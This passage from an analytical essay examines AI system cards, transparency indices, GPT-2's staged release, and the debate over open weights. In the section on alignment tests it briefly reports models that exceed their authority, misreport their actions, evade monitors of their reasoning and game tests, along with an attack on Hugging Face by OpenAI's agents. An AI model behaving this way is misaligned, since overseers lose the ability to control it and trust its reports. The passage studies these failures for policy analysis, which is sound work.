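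Surveys have since produced much larger numbers. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered casually, and a company doesn't progress 12 times as fast just because each person does some tasks 12 times as fast.

Estimating how much employees' productivity gains speed up a company's progress requires a model of how research works. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites a forecasting model in which research labour would have to be about eight times as fast to double overall progress. Redwood thought Anthropic might be assuming that the survey figure would have to be closer to 40, and asked it to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it. If the forecasting model were right and the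 latest survey accurate, Anthropic would already have passed the threshold for doubling progress. Neither is well established, so the survey doesn't settle the dispute.

METR had much better access than an ordinary reader, but it couldn't pass on most of what it learned. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report, mentions a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

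Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would add to the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it doesn't apply to the rule Anthropic uses to decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

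METR's conclusion still adds something to Anthropic's own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from developers for its work, although they give it access to models. It also reports that members of the METR team disagreed, so even people who had seen the redacted evidence did not find it conclusive.

### What a reader needs to find an error

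The most useful addition to a card would be a decision rule that the developer published before the test. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 is below the threshold if the central estimate must reach 2 to cross it, but not if the company must rule out 2 to stay below it, because the confidence interval extends to 2.28. Either rule is defensible, though the second is better when missing a danger would be worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Without a rule published in advance, readers can disagree with the developer's judgement but can't show that the developer broke its own standard.

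A card also has to identify the model and setup behind each result. If the developer tested an earlier version or switched off some safeguards, the card should explain how the released product differs and whether the difference is likely to raise or lower the score. If a threshold takes expected progress into account, the card should also state what progress the developer expects and cover the developer's unreleased models, even if it withholds their names and technical details.

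Readers then need a way to check the result. For ordinary benchmarks, the developer can publish the settings, number of runs and individual scores, so others can repeat the test or recalculate the average. For dangerous subjects, where the test is kept private, an outside evaluator can run it and report the result. Saying that an outsider "reviewed" the work is much less useful than saying what they saw, whether they reran anything, and where they disagreed.

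Anthropic deserves some credit for making the acceleration claim unusually easy to challenge. It published an estimate, a confidence interval and the results of its refits, and Mowshowitz used them to argue against its conclusion. A developer that publishes only its conclusion avoids this kind of criticism, so judging system cards by how many faults readers find would reward companies for disclosing less.

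## Whether cards and transparency scores change what people do

A card that helps readers find an error is useful only if someone then acts differently. Mitchell and colleagues expected that, with model cards, users would pick more suitable models, software developers would design around a model's weaknesses, and people harmed by a model could seek redress. They also expected model developers to have an extra reason to write cards, because the cards would help users find the right model.

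Researchers have tested parts of the question of whether cards and transparency scores change behavior by studying users who choose a model, developers who write model cards, and companies that outsiders publicly score for transparency.

### Users who choose a model

The largest study of model cards and their effect on users is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024; this Liang is not the one who led HELM). It counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because the teams behind popular models probably also have more time to write cards.

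A program searched each card for keywords to see which sections its author had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most users therefore couldn't have compared models on their limitations. Reporting of test results seems to have improved since then, judging by the cards Mamirov and colleagues examined in 2025, though the samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

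Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes and 600 words per card. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. The team then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

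In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. In the second batch, they rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, which is not representative of either batch.

Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should have reduced downloads in the control group too. Liang and colleagues also noted that the samples were small and called for larger randomised studies.

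Even if the 29% increase is real, it shows only that a detailed card can lead to more use, perhaps just because it gives clearer instructions for running the model. Some downloads also come from automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly, so they don't each represent a person's choice. More downloads are not always a good result, either. A card that warns that a model is unsuitable for medical advice should discourage people who want it for that purpose, but the lost downloads would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

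*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes hour-long interviews with analysts, half of whom rarely or never used programming tools. The interviewers asked them to compare an ordinary card with an interactive version designed to help non-experts probe a model. Interviews like these can show what confuses readers and what they prefer, but not whether a better card leads them to choose a better model.

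*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The gap between users and builders is too large to be due to chance. The policymakers' figure is not clearly different from the builders', because with only 56 respondents it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

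The survey also asked people how important 13 features were, including source citations, independent audits and public documentation, and whether their AI tool offered them. Smith and colleagues excluded "unsure" answers when calculating availability. If 30 of 100 users said a feature was available, 20 said it wasn't and 50 didn't know, they would have recorded 60% availability. Users get little benefit from a feature they don't know they have, so this method probably understates the problem. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy, which is hard to do with a document about how a developer trained a model.

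More information can also mislead. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which charts from popular tools for explaining a model's decisions often led data scientists to trust the tools too much.

Writing documents for a particular reader can make them more useful. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask who a disclosure is for and which decisions it might inform. They describe Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers find and stop similar threats. General model cards rarely have such a clear purpose.

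Buyers can also formally assess documentation when they choose a model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a documentation assessment matrix based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If public bodies used the matrix to choose models, a developer could lose a contract because its model card had too little detail. This seems more likely to affect choices than relying on individual users to read cards, but it would reward developers just for completing the form unless someone also checked the contents.

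### Developers who write the card

Writing a card could help even if nobody reads it, because a developer who has to list a model's limitations may notice one in time to fix it. Hugging Face provides a rough test of whether a template is enough, because it publishes guidance on writing cards and displays each model's description under the label "Model Card" but does not check the contents.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read model cards from Hugging Face and elsewhere and graded them against the original nine-section design. Even with a template and encouragement, most teams had adopted the name without giving enough information for someone to decide whether to use the model. The cards were especially weak on how the developers had collected data, what the evaluation statistics meant, and what they had done about ethical concerns.

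Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. It prompts them to fill in the card, particularly the sections on ethics, while they develop the model, and helps them keep the card up to date. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those using the tool adopted better documentation habits and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the model's context.

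Prompting people early is sensible because they can still change the data or the model. But people in a laboratory know that researchers are watching, and it's easy to write a thoughtful paragraph when a program prompts them to. We can't tell from Bhat and colleagues' study whether the participants would have kept using the tool under a deadline or built fairer models with it.

Software can fill in a section of a model card without the developer thinking about it. Of the 639 cards on Hugging Face that had an environmental section in 2022, 542 (84.8%) contained text inserted by model-building software. Without those 542, only 0.3% of all cards would have had an environmental section. Liang and colleagues welcomed the software because it could make developers more aware of their emissions, but they did not test whether it changed how anyone trained a model.

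Language models can now draft the rest of the card. In Toma and colleagues' experiment, the generated cards resembled the human-written ones least in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. As software gets better at those sections, a complete card will be weaker evidence that its developer thought about the risks. Prompts also have little effect when a company has decided not to discuss a subject. Some employees interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said their companies had decided this.

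### How the transparency index scores companies

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Each company can earn one point on each of the index's 100 indicators.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide the indicators into three groups:

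- 34 on the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy
- 30 on the model itself, such as its abilities, risks, safeguards and release
- 36 on what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse

Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. Each company can then reply by correcting the researchers or disclosing more. These replies raised scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025, so part of a company's score depends on how much effort it puts into responding.

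The index mostly rewards disclosure rather than good conduct. A company can earn a point for disclosing its data workers' pay and protections, even if the pay is low. Since 2025, it has also been able to earn some points by stating that it lacks certain information, such as energy use, and naming the supplier that has it. One exception is the indicator for open weights, which rewards a release decision that many people worried about misuse consider riskier than keeping the weights closed.

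The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM made its risk tests reproducible.

No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contain the questions used to test it. A model may have memorized the answers to those questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the model's training data. If the model gets all 200 right but only 60% of the rest, it will score 68%, which overstates how well it handles new questions. Nobody outside the company can correct for this without knowing the overlap.

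### Why the yearly averages do not show a simple trend

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, but each figure comes from a different scoring exercise.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public material | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |
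| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted from old ones, 9 unchanged |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies could use their reports to publish information for the first time. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and nobody can say how the 2025 companies would have scored on the 2024 ones. Several indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several abilities, but now has to list the abilities it trained for. Others became easier, for example by asking for only the five largest sources of data.

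The choice of companies had a large effect. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged more than 60 the year before. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the headline figure. If we also leave out Anthropic and Mistral, whose reports the researchers compiled in 2025, the remaining seven fell by less than two points on average. (These averages are calculated from the published scores and changes.)

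Some individual companies' scores changed much more than those small averages. Between 2024 and 2025, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, though this doesn't mean that companies in general became much less transparent. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions from training its model, and OpenAI named its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information for its newer model.

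The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports a fall from 58 to 40, but those figures come from Stanford's broader AI Index, which repeats the 2025 result.

### What companies did after outsiders graded them

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that grading changes disclosure. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that had also been in the 2023 edition published something new. They disclosed it in reports written for the index, so the index almost certainly affected at least when they published it. The new information ranged from valuable details, such as how much computing power companies had used for training, to things that were easy to disclose, such as that they did not use human labour to create training data.

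Companies also adapt to how the researchers award points. In 2025, the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied the format in almost every answer. This is fine if the format requires useful facts, but it means a high score partly reflects skill at filling in the form.

The effect of transparency scores depends on companies taking part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said such transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers have more reason to ask about a model's data and risks than someone using a free chatbot. Pressure from customers may therefore matter more than the ranking, though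 with so few companies, other explanations are hard to rule out.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers expected a legal duty to have more effect, and hoped that EU rules would improve disclosure about training data. But *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no published training data summaries from leading developers to assess.

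Grading safety more directly has not prevented companies from weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, publishes a separate AI Safety Index. In the summer of 2026, the index gave no company more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The companies might have weakened them further without the grading, but there is no ungraded group of similar companies to compare them with.

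### Linking disclosure to safer conduct

Disclosure can change what a company does when readers object to what they learn. Anthropic, for example, decided to make hidden safeguards visible after an outcry over a passage in the Fable 5 system card. But a company can also disclose a problem and leave it alone, or fix one without telling anybody, so higher transparency scores don't establish that models have become safer.

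Industry-wide incident counts can't establish this either. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while average transparency scores were falling. But far more people and companies were using AI by 2025, and people may have become better at reporting incidents, so the two trends could easily be unrelated.

Researchers could test how cards affect users by asking software buyers to choose between two models for a particular job, where the more capable model has a documented fault that makes it unsuitable. They would randomly give some buyers a full card and others a card that omits the fault, then compare the share in each group that chose the suitable model. Reliably detecting an increase in that share from 50% to 65% would take about 170 buyers in each group.

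To test whether ethical prompts change what developers do, researchers could randomly assign teams to receive them early in a project, at the end or not at all. They should then test the finished models for the faults the prompts mentioned, such as unequal error rates between groups, because judging the quality of the cards would show only whether the prompts had improved the writing.

Companies are the hardest to study because there are so few of them. The index's researchers could get around this by randomising practices instead of companies. They would grade every company on 40 safety practices that outsiders can observe, such as how quickly it repairs a reported flaw, but publish the grades for only a random 20 of those practices. If companies improved more on the published practices than on the others over the next year, publishing the grades had probably changed their conduct. If they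 only wrote more about the published practices, it had changed their disclosure.

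## Whether staged and restricted release reduces harm

A developer can act on its own test results before anyone else sees them by limiting who gets the model and when. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and documented it well enough for outsiders to judge what the delay achieved.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not publish the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, and withheld the training data and code. The largest version had been trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and on familiar subjects it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time.

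OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" for this approach in May, when it published the second of four versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | Early findings from partners and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
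| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and a final report |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI used size as a rough measure of danger. Releasing smaller versions first let it watch what people did with each one before publishing the next. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something similar.

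Four universities studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements. Cornell looked at whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, Oregon at bias, and Texas at detection. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described people discussing misuse but reported no evidence in public forums that anyone had carried it out. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement and said it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning may have briefly increased interest in the misuse it was meant to prevent.

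Developers who watch forums learn most about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other well-resourced groups are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### How convincing the text was and how well programs detected it

OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in an early survey from the Cornell research, run by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist with staff might, so the 72% figure overstates what the model could do unaided.

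Their later study used stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and 200 people per version each rated one story from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, whose score corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4.

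The difference between the two largest versions of GPT-2 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to publish the largest. But small increases can add up, and the largest version scored 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter one. Increases can also add up when Anthropic assesses only the changes since its last model.

The study was also narrow, since every story continued the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The averages don't include a human-written story for comparison. The study was still useful in showing that readers often noticed inaccuracies and explained them away. Accuracy improved more with model size than believability did, but readers cared more about believability.

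Detection worked fairly well in the laboratory. On an equal mix of human and machine text, a simple program was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. A better detector, built on another language model, was right about 95% of the time for the largest. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. A less accurate detector can flag mostly human text when machine text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from a machine. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text will catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human posts, so only 16% of its flags will be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be correct.

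The Middlebury researchers found a partial solution to this problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and the text it produced mostly matched each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. So if such a detector flags even one or two per cent of the posts from one network, investigators have good reason to suspect that the network is using a language model.

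OpenAI published the full version of the model even though readers found its text credible, extremists could adapt it, and detectors were not good enough to work alone. It did so largely because it had seen useful applications and no strong evidence of misuse, and because it knew that motivated people could build their own.

### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Some researchers thought OpenAI's caution was sensible and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Some evidence supported the second view. EFF, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists, but not academics, access to the full model before the announcement, and that alarming headlines followed. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms but no rigorous assessment of them.

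EFF also thought the policy kept independent researchers from studying the model's risks without stopping powerful groups, which could recreate the model. Less than six months before, Google had published in full an earlier language model, BERT, which had already led to a great deal of new research. EFF worried that other companies would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less.

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker fixes it, then publishes. EFF replied that no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for full publication. This was a good objection in February, when OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months.

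The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI. It argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever, that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered misuse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for publishing but did not say that OpenAI should have published.

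In May, OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with partners, which partly answered the complaint about research. But the partners were four universities, a small part of the field, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate.

The critics were right that others could copy the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling built their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students published the model, arguing that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Anyone could therefore download a rough equivalent of the largest GPT-2 about six months after the announcement,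 about three months before OpenAI released the original.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version but decided not to publish it. In *Addendum*, he explained that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed to build a better one. Hugging Face and the developers of GROVER, a similar model, also held back their larger versions for a time. OpenAI had admitted from the start that others could copy its work, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. It seems to have persuaded some people to be careful. But persuasion keeps a model unavailable only if everyone who can build it agrees. If five groups can build it and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 33% (0.8^5).

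### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the available choices on a scale with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
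| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes train it further | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model themselves, without some components such as training data | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Obtain everything, including the training data | BLOOM |

Further down the table, outsiders can do more research and the developer has less control. Closed release reduces some risks but concentrates power in a few wealthy companies, which decide what the model may say to people worldwide. Solaiman found that openness was common until GPT-2, and that large companies have since kept most of their powerful models closed.

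Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it means moving from one of the other levels to another over time. For example, OpenAI first hosted its image generator DALL·E 2 and offered an API seven months later. Developers decide separately whether to open each level to everyone or only to people they approve.

A leak can cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, and someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Solaiman notes that serious research on social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

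Publishing a model's weights is the one step a developer can't reverse. A company that hosts a model can change its safeguards for every user at once, suspend an account or withdraw the model. After people download the weights, the company can't delete the copies, monitor their use or prevent further sharing. People with copies can also train away the model's refusals, and they can keep using the old version after the company releases a safer one.

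This makes it worth learning about a model before opening it, but only if the developer is likely to learn something. Suppose an open release has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe release is worth 20 units and a dangerous one costs 100, so releasing immediately is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Hosting the model first reduces the value of a safe release to 17, because the benefits arrive later, but the developer can cancel if it discovers the danger. If it does so with probability p, waiting is worth

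0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × (1 − p) × 100 = 5.3 + 10p

Waiting is better if p is above 0.27. If the developer learns nothing, waiting only loses benefits, unless other people use the time to prepare.

### Staging by user and safeguard

OpenAI published each version of GPT-2 as files, so holding back the larger versions was almost the only control it had. Companies that host their models can now decide which users get which functions.

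In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. It later offered one model in two forms, Mythos 5.2 with restricted access and Fable 5.2 for general release. The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities immediately, whereas in 2019 legitimate users had to wait as long as spammers for the full GPT-2.

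OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers. According to OpenAI's account in thezvi, it planned to reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity refusals at launch only for a smaller, separately approved group. Each approval covers a particular field and use, which makes this approach much more precise than withholding a whole model. OpenAI still monitors approved users and restricts the most dangerous help.

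It also depends on safeguards that withstand people who try to get around them and on the company choosing trustworthy users, neither of which the 2019 approach needed. Solaiman warned that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved people share their access with others.

The choice of users also affects who benefits. A large software company can probably get approved for access more easily than a volunteer who maintains a program that millions of people use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, and that audits take place at the same time. A board could give access to a wider range of users, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result. The proposal still seems good, because developers now choose who gets the most useful version of a model.

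### Capability thresholds as release rules

If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer adds the safeguards it promised. Applying this rule still requires judgement about both the test results and the safeguards.

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Several added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that follows this approach requires evidence that a model is safe before releasing it without the added safeguards. This matters more as tests become less reliable, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

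Crossing a threshold usually changes the terms of a release without preventing it. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which Mowshowitz notes in thezvi is the highest level to test for. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of cybersecurity skill, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The model would be at the Critical level under either finding, so any further restriction depended on OpenAI's judgement.

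OpenAI has begun preparing for its Critical threshold in biology before any model has reached it, by developing four scenarios for analysing threats and safeguards. Planning early is sensible, because a company that waits until a model reaches the threshold will have to consider safeguards while customers press it to release a finished product.

A company can also change its own rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But every company can reason this way. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry, none has a significant lead, so none pauses.

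The change concerned pausing development, and Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview less than two months later. Restricting a model costs a company much less than pausing development, since the company can still sell the model to approved customers and keep working on the next one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and alignment tests

Choosing users carefully can reduce misuse, but it helps much less when the model exceeds its instructions, because an honest user may be the victim. This is probably why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

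The episode is good evidence that alignment tests can decide a release, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority or misreports what it did. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same if only outsiders were at risk.

It is also unclear how high the standard was. According to OpenAI's summary in thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. This suggests that OpenAI wanted a model to behave about as well as one already on the market. Mowshowitz expects these tests to become more misleading over time, so he argued that similar scores mean the company is losing ground. OpenAI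 could help outsiders judge this by publishing all three models' results on the same tests and the minimum it required.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't protect anyone from what it does while the company is testing or using it, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it, and warns that a model that helps with research could give researchers misleading results, which they might rely on in later safety decisions. Release rules take effect too late to address these risks, so OpenAI has added monitoring and stronger containment for internal training and testing.

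### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights think these restrictions have drawbacks that companies tend to overlook. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

Safety researchers often need a model's weights. They have to examine the weights to understand how the model works internally. To repeat an experiment, they need the same model to remain available, but companies regularly retire the models they host. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate studies. One team simulating human behaviour online, including toxic comments, used a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output it was studying.

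Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers and adapt it to confidential records without sending those records to anyone. A hosting company's promise not to look at the data is weaker protection, because the customer usually can't verify it.

Publishing a model's weights also helps competition. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Once Meta published the weights, other companies could build products on the models without paying for the training again. They could also adapt the models to languages and uses that Meta had little reason to serve. Products that depend on the same closed model may all fail in the same way, while adapted open models are likely to be more varied.

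Finally, open weights let more people decide what a model should refuse. This is a strong argument for releasing them if reasonable people disagree about what is offensive or politically balanced.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to the benefits of open models. Studying where a model's biases come from requires its training data, which many developers of open models keep private. Developers of open models usually don't see how people use their models, so they have less feedback for improving them. Open models also don't change how few companies make the processors.

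On risk, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working out the marginal risk of a particular misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

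"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its steps for assessing the added risk of open models to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it. The comparison also has to account for the weaknesses of closed models, since a closed model with weak safeguards may be almost as useful to an attacker as an open one.

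Intimate images made without consent were the clearest case of added risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image generators let them train a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use that model. The software ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so withdrawing the general models was no longer practical. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against models tailored to make these images and against the images' distribution.

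In 2024 they estimated that automated searches for software flaws would add little risk, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between them. Companies are now restricting their best models partly to preserve defenders' better access. A strong open model would be available to attackers and defenders on the same day, but it would also be available to volunteer maintainers whom a company might not approve for access.

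Under the framework, anyone who wants to keep a model's weights closed has to name the harm and show that closing them would reduce it, which is a reasonable requirement. But the framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it gives no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The case for openness is very strong for models that add little to what people can already do. It is weakest for the first model with a severely dangerous skill, because a mistaken release can't be undone and there is no existing tool to compare the model with.

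### How much time restriction buys

Restriction delays public access to a dangerous ability only until someone publishes a comparable model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in 2025, using a different measure, by about three months on average. The two methods differ too much to show how quickly the gap shrank. Both measure general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

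The cost of reproducing a given level of ability also falls quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20. That figure is probably for the smallest version, so it isn't directly comparable with the $50,000 for the Brown University students' model, but the largest version had also become far cheaper to train.

A few months of restricted release can be valuable if defenders use them well. If a restricted model lets approved organisations repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws in their software each week, about 25% of the flaws will be left after 13 weeks (0.9^13) and about 6% after 26 weeks. If they repair only 3% a week, about 67% will be left after 13 weeks. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if the people repairing them can't keep up, so companies that restrict a model for this reason should also help pay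 for the repairs.

The same reasoning suggests that restricting release is less useful against harms that nobody can prepare for in a few months. Propaganda is one example, since a software update can't fix society's vulnerability to it. Delaying release only postpones such harms unless it leads to something specific, such as a better detector.

### What would have happened without staging

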